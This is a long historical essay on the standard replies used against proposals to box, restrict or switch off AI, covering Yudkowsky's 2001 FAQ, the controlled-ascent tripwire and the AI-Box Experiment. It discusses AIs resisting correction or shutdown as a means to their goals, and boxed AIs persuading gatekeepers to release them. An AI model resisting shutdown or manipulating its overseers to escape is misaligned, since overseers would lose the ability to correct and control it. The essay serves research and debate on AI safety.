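# FAQs and standard essays used to answer proposals to box, restrict or switch off AI

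## The proposals, the institute and the forums

A containment proposal is any plan to make a powerful AI safe by restraining it, whether through isolation, limits on its outputs, added rules or an off switch. The rival approach relies on giving the AI goals that are good for people. Writers have argued over the two since at least the early 1990s, mostly online. From 2001 onward, people in certain forums often answered containment proposals with a link to a FAQ, a wiki page or an essay. These pages usually came from the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, or from LessWrong, the web community that grew up beside it. In this report, a reference text is a page of this kind, and a standard reply is an answer that different people repeat in much the same form.

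The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, a mind much better than the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in 1998, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts it (MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013). Bostrom included social skills among the fields, which matters for containment because almost every restraint involves a person.

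### Four proposals

Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel to its operators. For example, the AI might run on a sealed computer with a screen but no network connection, and a gatekeeper would decide whether to let it out. The idea has a good record, since biologists handle dangerous pathogens in sealed laboratories and programmers run untrusted software in isolation. James Rogers argued for a strong version on an email list in October 2000, in a message that Fabulich (2000) quotes in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*. Rogers wrote that an AI "has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else". He argued that if safeguards were not ready when AI arrived, its developers should put hard limits on its resources until they were. He expected a constrained AI to be extraordinarily useful even below its potential.

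An oracle AI only answers questions. Much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence is information, such as a proof or a drug design, and they can check an answer before deciding whether to act on it. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but warns that they are not particularly safe. A tool AI is similar. It works out options and displays them but does not act on them, much as a route planner shows a driver several roads. People who favour tools often add that such a program does not need any aims of its own.

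Rules against harm are familiar from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which every robot has three laws and the first forbids it to injure a human being. An engineer's version puts a filter between the AI's plans and its actions to cancel anything harmful. This doesn't require solving ethics first, since legal systems forbid murder without a full theory of right conduct. Even a short list of forbidden acts might rule out the worst outcomes.

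An off switch requires even less knowledge in advance, because operators only have to notice when an AI has gone wrong, not foresee how it might. Factories fit emergency stops to their machinery for the same reason. Computers also run on electricity that people control. A switch can back up the other measures if a box fails or a filter misses something.

A large part of these plans' appeal is that they look like ordinary engineering. None of them requires anyone to settle what goals an AI should have, which looks like a philosophical question.

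### The institute's answer

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Its stated purpose, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from a tax filing, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital F, is the institute's technical term for an AI whose own goals are good for people. The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in December 2012. The next month it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to keep people from confusing the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

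MIRI's general objection to restraint is that constraints "pit human design skills against superintelligence". MIRI wrote this about rules and filters, but the reasoning also applies to boxes and switches. People design a barrier by imagining ways around it and closing them. A mind much better than theirs at finding ways around things will probably find some they missed, and if the barrier stands between the AI and its goals, the AI has a reason to look. A second barrier to protect the first has the same weakness. An AI with good goals has no reason to remove those goals, so nobody has to outwit it. MIRI therefore concludes that safety has to come from the AI's goals.

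Both halves of this are older than the institute. Muehlhauser (2012), then its executive director, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk that includes an entry from before 1966 with the idea that the important thing will be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) argued against confinement in *Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge was answering the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine machines of more than human intelligence and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would get out over years of the prisoner's time. The LessWrong user satchlj reposted the passage long afterwards in *satchlj's Shortform*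 and wondered how much anyone had added since.

By the end of 1998 the reply was already standard. On 9 December 1998 Brian Atkins (almost certainly the later co-founder) asked an email list whether it had discussed secure containment before. Many people there seemed to think that an AI would break out whatever anyone did, which Atkins found "a little far-fetched". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, answered that no software is perfectly secure, that a superintelligence might manipulate the people it deals with, and that the hardware could have weaknesses. He added that heavy precautions might slow the AI a thousandfold, and that less scrupulous groups would then have theirs about ten years earlier. Unlike the others, this last objection would hold even for a perfect box.

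Yudkowsky did not claim to have shown that containment must fail, and allowed that "no matter what you do" might be too strong. He asked who would "bet the planet on everything going right" when so many separate things could go wrong. That puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the box, which is reasonable if the alternative is safer, but the 1998 post offered no alternative. It closed by advising people to leave a higher intelligence alone, as they should an economy, because they can't predict or steer either one. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The case against restraint therefore came before the case for designing goals, and a person can accept one without the other.

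Fabulich replied to Rogers in 2000 that an AI that can communicate can also persuade, and that one that can't is "a giant space heater" that its owners might as well terminate. This argument is hard to fault as an answer to total isolation, but it fits Rogers's proposal badly. Fabulich was writing about an AI "markedly smarter than we are", and hard limits on resources were meant to keep the AI from reaching that point before people were ready.

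### Two premises

Whether such limits could hold depends on how fast an AI would improve. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, and MIRI quotes it at the head of its FAQ. Suppose a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. A gatekeeper could then no longer rely on experience, because a box that held last month's system may have to hold something far more capable, and there may be no second attempt after a failure. Speed alone would make a difference. At the institute's 2007 summit, Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain running a million times faster would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep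 Humans Around As Pets?*).

The economist Robin Hanson doubted this premise from early on. In an exchange of September 1998, reprinted in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he disputed the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that in the last century computers had become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might not yet have enough total power to matter, and that this could change once their power dwarfed that of human brains. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and still estimated that the economy would double perhaps every two years, which would be startling but slow enough for people to find a leak and fix it.

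Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again at length in November and December 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Containment looks much more promising if Hanson is right than if Yudkowsky is.

Rapid improvement would give an AI the ability to defeat a restraint, but not a motive. For the motive, the institute relied on the claim that more resources and continued operation help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI whose only goal is to prove a theorem, for example, will do better with more computers and cannot prove it if someone turns it off. It would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody had programmed it to fear death or want power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known version of this argument. Bailey lists the four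 drives that Omohundro described at the 2007 summit as efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. MIRI has a similar list and adds that an AI would tend to keep its original goals, since it would stop working towards them if they were changed.

This premise applies to the machines Omohundro was describing, self-improving AIs that act as ultra-rational economic agents and always choose whatever best serves their aims. A program that ranks some options, prints them and stops may not be such an agent, which is why people kept proposing oracles and tools. These designs were meant to remove the motive and leave the ability in place. The institute's side then had to show that a machine able to answer hard questions would end up pursuing goals anyway, and much of the later argument is about whether it would.

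Even if both premises are true, it does not follow from the failure of restraints that we should rely on goals. MIRI concedes that Friendly AI is "a harder project than often supposed", because nobody knows how to state human values precisely enough for a machine. If goals are that hard to get right, a fallible box around a well-meant AI could be worth having, and Armstrong's phrase "strictly safer" suggests the same. The institute's argument is strongest against people who offer restraint as a substitute for good goals, and much weaker against those who want it as a second line of defence.

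### The forums

The early exchanges took place on Extropians, the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. One of the founders, commenting at Roots of Progress, dates the list's discussions to the early 1990s. Bostrom (2005) recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that in the mid-1990s the list gave many people their first encounter with transhumanism, which favours using technology to extend human capacities. His history also shows that people in this milieu were used to explaining their ideas through FAQs. When Bostrom and David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, a *Transhumanist FAQ* was one of its two founding documents, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts.

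Yudkowsky set up a more specialised mailing list, SL4, whose first email went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling an idea about the future is. One member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that an important topic was whether AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous. The list was not intended for beginners, and its website described the chat room, in contrast to the list, as "sometimes newbie-friendly".

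Yudkowsky grew frustrated with these discussions and came to think that people needed to learn how to reason before they could help with AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, this is why he turned to teaching. He taught through Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. His essays there, written up to 2009, became known as the Sequences because they formed thematic series, which, according to the EA Forum, were meant to be read in a set order.

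Those essays were LessWrong's first content. *Timeline of the rationality community* (Rice) dates the site's test version to 26 February 2009, general posting to 5 March and the wiki to 12 March. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views on the best days, then declined until a new team led by Oliver Habryka took over in 2017. Bloom (2019) recounts the revival in *A brief history of LessWrong*.

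A sensible person thinks of boxing within minutes of hearing about the problem, so every wave of newcomers to the forums proposed it again. A careful answer to a one-line proposal takes a page, and after writing several, most people would rather paste a link. On the mailing lists they often had nothing convenient to paste. Atkins had to ask in 1998 whether the subject had come up before, and as late as 2012 a reader commenting on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the LessWrong version of Muehlhauser's timeline, found that the old Extropians archive barred search engines, so none of its posts showed up in Google. Essays and wiki pages with permanent addresses solved that problem.

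Standard answers also changed the conversation, because a link addresses the usual version of a proposal, and someone with an unusual version, like Rogers with his temporary limits, may get a reply to a different idea. On LessWrong, regulars treated the Sequences as expected reading, so a link could also imply that the newcomer should have looked there first.

The main texts and exchanges, by date:

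- June 2001: the FAQ in *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's first full account of its programme.
- 2002: Yudkowsky's page on the AI-Box Experiment, a role-playing game between a "boxed AI" and a gatekeeper.
- 2008: "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky's parable about a fast-thinking civilisation.
- 2008 and 2012: "Dreams of Friendliness", Yudkowsky's essay on oracle AI, and his later reply on tool AI.
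- 2010: a proposal on LessWrong to test AIs in a sandbox, with the answers it drew.
- 2011 to 2013: the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, the institute's general introduction for newcomers.
- After March 2009: the LessWrong wiki's page on AI boxing, and one-line summaries of the same case.
- 2016 to 2026: answers to "just turn it off", from several authors.

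## The FAQ in "Creating Friendly AI" (2001)

On 15 June 2001 the institute published its first full plan for an AI with good goals, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The plan is nearly as long as a book and describes how programmers might build such a mind, with an FAQ of about fifteen pages near the end. Yudkowsky drew the FAQ's questions from years of argument on mailing lists.

In the preamble, Yudkowsky warned that the answers were only "snap summaries" with lists of sections to read. He meant them for people without time for the whole work, and for people with an objection so strong that they would stop reading unless they knew someone had considered it. He also addressed anyone who had "been directed straight to this page", so he expected people to link to the FAQ from the start. In the preface, he wrote that an entry might not settle the reader's question, "but it will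 at least tell you that someone has thought about it". Some entries do no more than that. The entry on whether AIs will be selfish, for instance, only refers the reader to an earlier section.

### Thirteen questions about human nature

Thirteen of the questions come under one heading, which asks whether AIs will necessarily have a certain human quality and leaves the quality blank. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction, directed readers to these thirteen for quick answers. Yudkowsky's general reply came from evolutionary biology. Natural selection took millions of years to assemble the many interacting parts of a trait such as selfishness or resentment. He argued that such a trait will not turn up in source code by accident, any more than pizza will start growing on palm trees.

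Question 2.6 is whether AIs will decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's. Yudkowsky asked in reply where those goals would come from. He wrote that Friendliness "is what the AI wants to do", not a set of commands laid over its real desires, and compared it to his own altruism, which nobody had forced on him. This is an argument against the idea that a lust for power would appear in the code by itself. It doesn't address bad goals that programmers add by mistake, and elsewhere in the document he called programmer error "nearly certain".

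Question 2.10 asks how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goals, and the answer begins "You don't!" If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, Yudkowsky wrote, "you've already lost". He thought programmers should leave the AI's goals unlocked and get it to see bad changes as bad. Gandhi, for example, could have chosen to become evil, but he had no reason to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. This explains why good goals might last, but not how anyone would know that the goals were good to begin with. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a different question, and that in a way the whole document was about it.

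The question people asked Yudkowsky most often was whether a useful habit such as curiosity might displace the AI's main goal. He answered it in nine numbered points, then wrote a script for this type of conversation under question 2.13, which reads "But . . .". He called the script the "Standard" discussion. It has two speakers, "Somebody" and "Me", and blanks for the human trait.

If the trait is self-protection, somebody first worries that the AI will decide to protect itself. Yudkowsky's character answers that the instinct to do so evolved, and that evolved instincts don't simply appear in code. Somebody then objects that everyone needs to protect themselves, so the AI will see the need too. The character grants that self-protection is sometimes useful, but says the AI can then do it as a means to Friendliness, without a separate desire for it. The last objection is that the AI will build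 itself an instinct anyway, because instincts are more efficient. The character replies that the gain in speed would be tiny, and that a Friendly AI would not accept horrifying consequences to get it.

Those later replies hold only if the AI's main goal is Friendliness. If its goal is badly specified, the same reasoning leads to Omohundro's later argument, in which an AI protects itself without any instinct to do so. The script is a fair response to the mistake it was written for, which people evidently made often. But someone who learns it will look for the human instinct behind an objection, and the script doesn't fit objections that have none.

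### No question about boxes or switches

The FAQ has no question about sealing an AI in a box or unplugging it, though Yudkowsky had answered Brian Atkins on the subject in 1998. The closest are question 3.2, on what happens if something goes wrong, and question 3.3, on what happens if something goes wrong anyway. Yudkowsky didn't mention switching the AI off in his answer to either. He replied to the first that "any damn fool" can design a system that works when nothing goes wrong, which was why his document was so long. His answer to 3.3 was that nothing is perfectly safe, and that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting.

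"Creating Friendly AI" distinguishes a forecaster's caution from a designer's. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes that few people will cross it, while a cautious engineer calculating its strength assumes crowds of heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the engineer's way. His table of assumptions lists the belief that someone can always "pull the plug" on the first version as suitable for a cautious forecaster but not for a cautious designer. He wanted the designer to assume that the AI could go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and that the first version has to be right.

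This is a sensible way to design goals, since goals that are safe without an off switch will also be safe with one. But it is no argument against having the switch, just as designing a bridge for heavy trucks is no argument against posting a weight limit.

"Creating Friendly AI" mentions boxing only once, far from the FAQ. Yudkowsky asked readers to accept for the moment that an unfriendly AI beyond human level "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. He did not argue for this there and treated it as a separate topic. He addressed it directly in the scripted dialogue on his 2002 AI-Box page.

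### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky's other reason was that he thought people usually wanted to restrain an AI because of a mistake about minds. He called this mistake the adversarial attitude, the habit of expecting AIs to be hostile in human ways, which leads people to "enslave or cripple" them. His argument has five steps.

1. Humans resent orders and rebel against chiefs because their ancestors competed for food and mates in tribes. An AI has no such ancestors, so it won't resent its makers unless someone builds resentment in.
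2. All its wants therefore come from its design, and there is no hidden nature for a restraint to hold down. *What is Friendly AI?* compares restraint to charging at a locked door and finding it ajar.
3. An AI that can rewrite itself will eventually review all its own code. If programmers delete a fast sorting routine, it will write another, because it has a use for one. If they insert a craving for ice cream, it will take the code as evidence that somebody wanted it to crave ice cream, and will ignore the craving if that isn't a good enough reason.
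4. A rule that the AI has no reason of its own to keep will go the same way. To save the rule, programmers must add inhibitions against removing it, then more inhibitions to protect those, and still more to cut off any line of thought that might undermine them. Every gain in intelligence becomes a threat, and they start to prefer a stupid AI. This is the "Adversarial Swamp".
5. A lasting safeguard therefore needs the AI's agreement.

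Yudkowsky thought it would be easier than it sounds to get a Friendly AI to agree to safeguards. If asked to assess another AI that was new and untested, it would recommend safeguards, and since it has no bias in its own favour, it should recommend them for itself too. He called this state "unity of will", and he did not object to a programmer worrying about every possible malfunction, as long as the worry was not about a rebellion.

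The first two steps are persuasive against the robots in films, which resent their makers, but an AI can resist its makers without resentment. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI whose fixed, highest goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides that it wants red cars, the AI resists having its goal changed because it predicts that its altered self would stop painting cars green. A mistake in the AI's goals has therefore made it resist correction. The institute proposed having the AI treat its goals as uncertain estimates of what people want, which people could then correct, and expected this to take relatively little work. That may be right, but the proposal doesn't help someone who has tried to build such an AI and failed.

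The third and fourth steps concern rules inside the AI's own code, but the AI can't revise a locked room or a power cable by thinking. It might defeat either one by other means, but that needs a separate argument, and the document offers only the remark about the basement. The Swamp is also a smaller problem than it first sounds. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that inhibitions can protect themselves, so programmers would not need an infinite series of them, although there might still be endless lines of thought to block.

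"You've already lost" is a claim about power. It is plausible for a superintelligence but probably false for an AI at an early stage, since *What is Friendly AI?* itself grants that an infantlike AI that resisted its programmers would not have much luck. How long that stage lasts depends on how fast the AI improves. The fifth step also creates a problem, because a safeguard that needs the AI's agreement is weakest when the AI's goals have gone wrong, which is when the safeguard is needed.

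### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky did propose one restraint, a "controlled ascent", in which the AI holds back its growth while the programmers finish their work on its goals. In its simplest form, this is an automatic off switch. An AI's capacity for sudden growth depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how good its goals are, so without the restraint it might quickly pass human level before that work is done.

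The trigger is a counter of the improvements a program has made to itself since its programmers last pressed a button, which they do regularly to confirm that they have looked at it and that all seems well. Suppose a simple program normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day, each something like a new rule of thumb or a better setting. If the programmers go away for two weeks, it will normally make 14,000 improvements unobserved, and nothing happens. At 50,000, or fifty days' worth of growth, the program stops improving itself and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down. Yudkowsky wanted it to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

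In a primitive program this limit is ordinary code. A more intelligent program might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours, decide that this was a fault and fix it, so for a mature AI Yudkowsky made the limit part of its goals. The AI wants to improve because it expects a better version of itself to do people more good. But unobserved growth also raises the chance that it will go wrong without anyone noticing, and at some point the danger outweighs the benefit. In his illustration, the value that the AI puts on further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 when the count reaches 50,000. The AI then prefers not to grow, although a strong enough reason could still outweigh the −100. At 51,000 the value falls to −10,000, and the AI goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. The improvements it has already made keep their value, so it doesn't try to undo them.

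Yudkowsky accepted this restraint because the AI would have its own reason to obey it. It would know that it is fallible and see that outside guidance makes a good result more likely. But he also allowed hidden backup code for AIs of middling ability, which would shut the AI down at 51,050 if it had passed both limits. He thought this would work better if the AI did not know about it. The AI only had to be able to agree, on finding the code later, that its younger self had needed it. This is a large concession, because such a switch works on an AI that has not yet agreed to anything, which is close to what the people proposing off switches wanted.

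Yudkowsky called the coded version "only a makeshift safeguard". It could miss an AI that made a few very large improvements, or one that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. He wanted any pause to be short enough that careless rivals would not get ahead, and doubted that a permanent one could make sense to any well-designed AI. Even so, he recommended the feature for every self-improving system, whatever its purpose. A newcomer who asked about off switches and followed a link to the FAQ would not have learned this. Alex_Altair's later wiki summary of the document, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, described controlled ascent in one sentence as a temporary delay at the programmers' request.

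### Regulation and Hibbard's critique

The argument about the Swamp doesn't apply directly to laws, because they restrain the people who build an AI. Yudkowsky still objected to laws, and expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". Every proposal he had heard would have required some feature because it sounded unbreakable. He thought legislators would choose such features and treat the flexible goals in his own design as loopholes. He also argued that courts could not check what mattered, just as a law could force programmers to write code that looks modular but could not make them understand modularity. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendliness right. A ban seemed even less realistic to him, because some country or group would ignore it while computers kept getting faster. (MIRI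 itself later called for a halt.) In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, posted to a political mailing list the same year, he forecast "a good chance" that government would interfere and make a mess of things.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this trust in researchers was misplaced. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that researchers would not choose the AIs' goals. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and the corporations and governments that owned them would want profits or military power. Because the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "valid", these owners could define them to suit themselves. He thought only a public movement for regulation could make the owners protect everyone's interests, much as regulation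 already restrained the makers of cars and household chemicals.

Yudkowsky answered within a day and called the document "confessedly incomplete" on definitions. On politics, he thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world and the real risk is that somebody does it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it fair ones. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He was concerned only with AIs capable of rapid self-improvement, and might leave other kinds to ordinary politics.

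The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about speed, since regulation and careful review can help only if AI arrives gradually. Hibbard largely accepted this and expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the great leap. In an earlier reply, he had cited nuclear power, where government workers already regulate the safety of difficult designs.

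Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said none of them had managed it so far. Hibbard proposed one three days later. Any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps a million billion operations per second, would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would judge happiness from faces, voices and body language. Enforcement might include making powerful chips stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Inspectors would work within licensed design teams, and treaties would cover other countries. Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail, such as a project reaching human level with a ten-thousandth of that computing power.

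Yudkowsky objected to the compulsory goal because an AI that valued signs of happiness could drug everyone, or replace people with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and would seem to work well until it had the power to do so. Hibbard replied that an intelligent AI would learn what really makes people happy, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich love for its mother. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, since an AI can understand what people meant by a goal and still pursue the one they gave it. But his objection did not apply to the speed threshold, the chips and the inspectors, which could also enforce a simple order to stop without any theory of good goals. His other complaint, that Congress does not know how little it knows, is weaker against a limit that officials can measure.

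In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone but a government could enforce a safe design, and whether the institute planned to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react". In 2003 Yudkowsky had ruled out forcing Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it. If he was right, and regulation was hopeless too, safety depended on a careful builder finishing first.

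### What Yudkowsky withdrew

In June 2006 Yudkowsky announced a draft chapter on AI and global risk as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 document. Hibbard complained that the chapter criticised ideas he had since revised. Yudkowsky replied that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* either, and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". He asked only that anyone who used it that way mention that he had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards".

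That withdrawal was general, and Yudkowsky did not go through the claims one by one. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described his 2001 self as fighting "a rearguard action against the truth" and finding new reasons for the same old plan. A LessWrong post, *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, describes everything he wrote on AI before 2006 as obsolete. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion of the document's place in the institute's own FAQ, one of its defenders still thought everyone should read it, partly because Yudkowsky's later proposals were hard to understand without it.

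In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI. With good goals expected to take so little work, boxes and compulsory rules looked like wasted effort. Once the 2001 design was abandoned, good goals were further off, which should have made a temporary restraint more attractive. The institute's later FAQ still repeated the 2001 objection to restraint.

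## The AI-Box Experiment page (2002)

Yudkowsky's 2001 FAQ did not cover boxes, but he wrote a separate page about them a year later. He announced it to the Extropians list on 6 July in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). The message opens with the question "Does this conversation sound familiar?" The conversation is between two invented speakers and also opens the page.

Person1 suggests sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they were convinced it was safe. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but a "transhuman" AI, one well above human level, would simply convince them to let it out, because "Humans are not secure." Person1 can't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to change the mind of someone who had decided to keep it in the box. Person2 then offers a bet. They will talk in a private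 chat channel for at least two hours, with Person2 playing the AI and Person1 the gatekeeper. If the AI is still in its box at the end, Person2 pays $10.

The dialogue resembles the "Standard" discussion in the FAQ, except that Yudkowsky's character in the FAQ answers every objection, while Person2 meets the last one with a challenge. A challenge suits this objection because someone who says "I can't imagine being persuaded" is describing the limits of their imagination, which more argument about superhuman minds probably won't change. The page was also easy to share, since Yudkowsky licensed it for anyone to copy unaltered, and he asked readers to consider blogging it. A newcomer who followed a link to it would find someone else making the same proposal, then the names of two people who had taken the bet and lost.

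Person2's concession about less intelligent AIs covers much of Rogers's 2000 proposal, which was to hold an AI below its potential until safeguards were ready. Person1's plan is also only one kind of boxing, in which the gatekeeper must talk to the AI and decide whether it is safe, so a gatekeeper who always says no has abandoned the plan. The page contains little that directly answers someone who wants to use a boxed AI's work without ever releasing the AI.

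### The rules

Nathan Russell played the first game as gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean played the second in July, for $20. Both let the AI out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, as a guide for other people's games. He reported that he had followed the AI player's rules in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the protocol earlier.

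The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Getting the gatekeeper to type the words by mistake does not count. The AI player can't offer or threaten anything outside the story, but can argue by any means within it, honest or not. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the minimum time and can resist in any way, including by simply refusing or by dropping out of character. If the players disagree about a rule, the gatekeeper decides.

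Some of these conditions make the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be with a real box, and others make it harder.

| Condition of the game | With a real box | Who benefits in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets out only if the gatekeeper chooses to release it | An AI might get out without anyone deciding to release it | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper has to listen for two hours | Gatekeepers might have to hold out for years | Gatekeeper |
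| One gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult friends | A laboratory could require several people to agree | AI player |
| The AI player supplies the results of any test on the AI | A laboratory could run its own tests and have others check them | AI player |
| The gatekeeper's only outside stake is a small sum of money | A wrong release could be a catastrophe, but refusing could also cost a great deal | Unclear |

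Yudkowsky justified the rule about tests by saying that an advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. That may be true of a superintelligence, but the rule assumes the AI has this ability, so the game can't be evidence for it. He said he used a single gatekeeper because he wanted to settle a dispute about whether an AI could change one determined person's mind. He listed games with a committee as a possible variant but said he didn't have time to run them.

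### The record

The page lists two games, both of which Yudkowsky won. He later played three more, which he never added. At first he would play only people who wanted to box a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. Then people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. They seemed more curious than convinced that an AI could not persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. Carl Shulman, who later worked with the institute, let the AI out, but Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

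His full record is therefore three wins in five, or 60 per cent, but five games are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If every game has the same chance of a win and no game affects another, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 95 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance, three or more wins in five would happen only about one time in forty. With a 95 per cent chance, three or fewer wins would be about equally rare. The two games on the page, taken alone, give an interval of roughly 16 to 100 per cent. Adding the losses missing from the page hardly changes the low end, but it corrects the impression that the AI player always wins.

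Even so, the record is strong evidence against the idea that nobody would ever give in. If each gatekeeper had a 1 per cent chance of releasing the AI, a series of five games would produce three or more releases about once in 100,000 series.

Both calculations treat the players as a random sample of possible gatekeepers, but the players volunteered, Yudkowsky chose among them, and he decided when to stop. Most were also interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it. A laboratory would presumably choose gatekeepers who are hard to persuade, and the interval doesn't account for any of this.

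The money may have mattered too. Yudkowsky won the first two games, which had small stakes, but only one of the three with large stakes. This is weak evidence, since three wins placed at random among five games would include both small-stakes games 30 per cent of the time. But Shulman's account of his loss also suggests that money mattered. He intended to be indifferent to it because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that the AI player could not win against anyone who had a real motive to hold out from outside the game, and that beating him had made Yudkowsky overconfident.

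Real gatekeepers would have far more at stake, but that would not necessarily make them safer. A bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after coming to believe, within the story, that release would be right, and a real gatekeeper who came to believe this would have no such reason. Real stakes would also include reasons to release the AI, as Shulman pointed out, because a friendly AI could do enormous good if released.

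Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 further games. According to LessWrong's wiki page *AI Boxing*, Corwin approached the gatekeepers, set no time limit, and won many of the games but not all. Without the number of wins, a win rate can't be calculated. The games still suggest that the result did not depend on Yudkowsky's talent or on gatekeepers who had asked to play.

People kept playing by the 2002 rules long afterwards. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat. Reports like this show that the result can be repeated, but not how often, since gatekeepers who refuse for the full two hours have less to write about.

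Yudkowsky wrote on the page that the results of his own games were "strictly anecdotal evidence", and left readers to decide whether that was better than none. People who cited the games later, including in the institute's own FAQ, did not always repeat this caveat.

### Secrecy

The players may reveal only who won, unless both agree to reveal more. On 9 July 2002, a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, and Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers of a transcript to decide that they would not have been convinced. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, they would find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password is the master password to a computer).

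His first reason has some merit. An argument that persuaded one person after hours of conversation about their own views may look weak to a stranger who already knows how the game ended. Secrecy also lets both players speak without worrying about embarrassment.

But the secrecy hides why a gatekeeper gave in, which readers need to know to judge the result. An argument that would work on almost anyone would be alarming for every box, while a reason peculiar to one gatekeeper would mainly be grounds for choosing gatekeepers carefully. Shulman's curiosity about the methods is a reason of the second kind, and outsiders know of it only because he mentioned it. Yudkowsky later said that there was no clever special trick and that he had done it the hard way, which fits persuasion tailored to each person much better than the universal key suggested by the joke about a root password.

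Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from past failures. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser argued that a laboratory that took the danger seriously would want its gatekeepers to study those failures. Another poster, Arenamontanus, knew some of the players and thought them sincere, but wanted researchers to do the experiment properly, drop the secrecy and publish the results so that academics could cite them as more than an anecdote.

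A third poster suspected that the players had made the whole thing up. This seems unlikely, because the gatekeepers announced their own defeats and several people would have had to keep up the pretence for years. Yudkowsky also went on to lose two games played for large sums, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had been arranging his wins.

### Objections on the Extropians list

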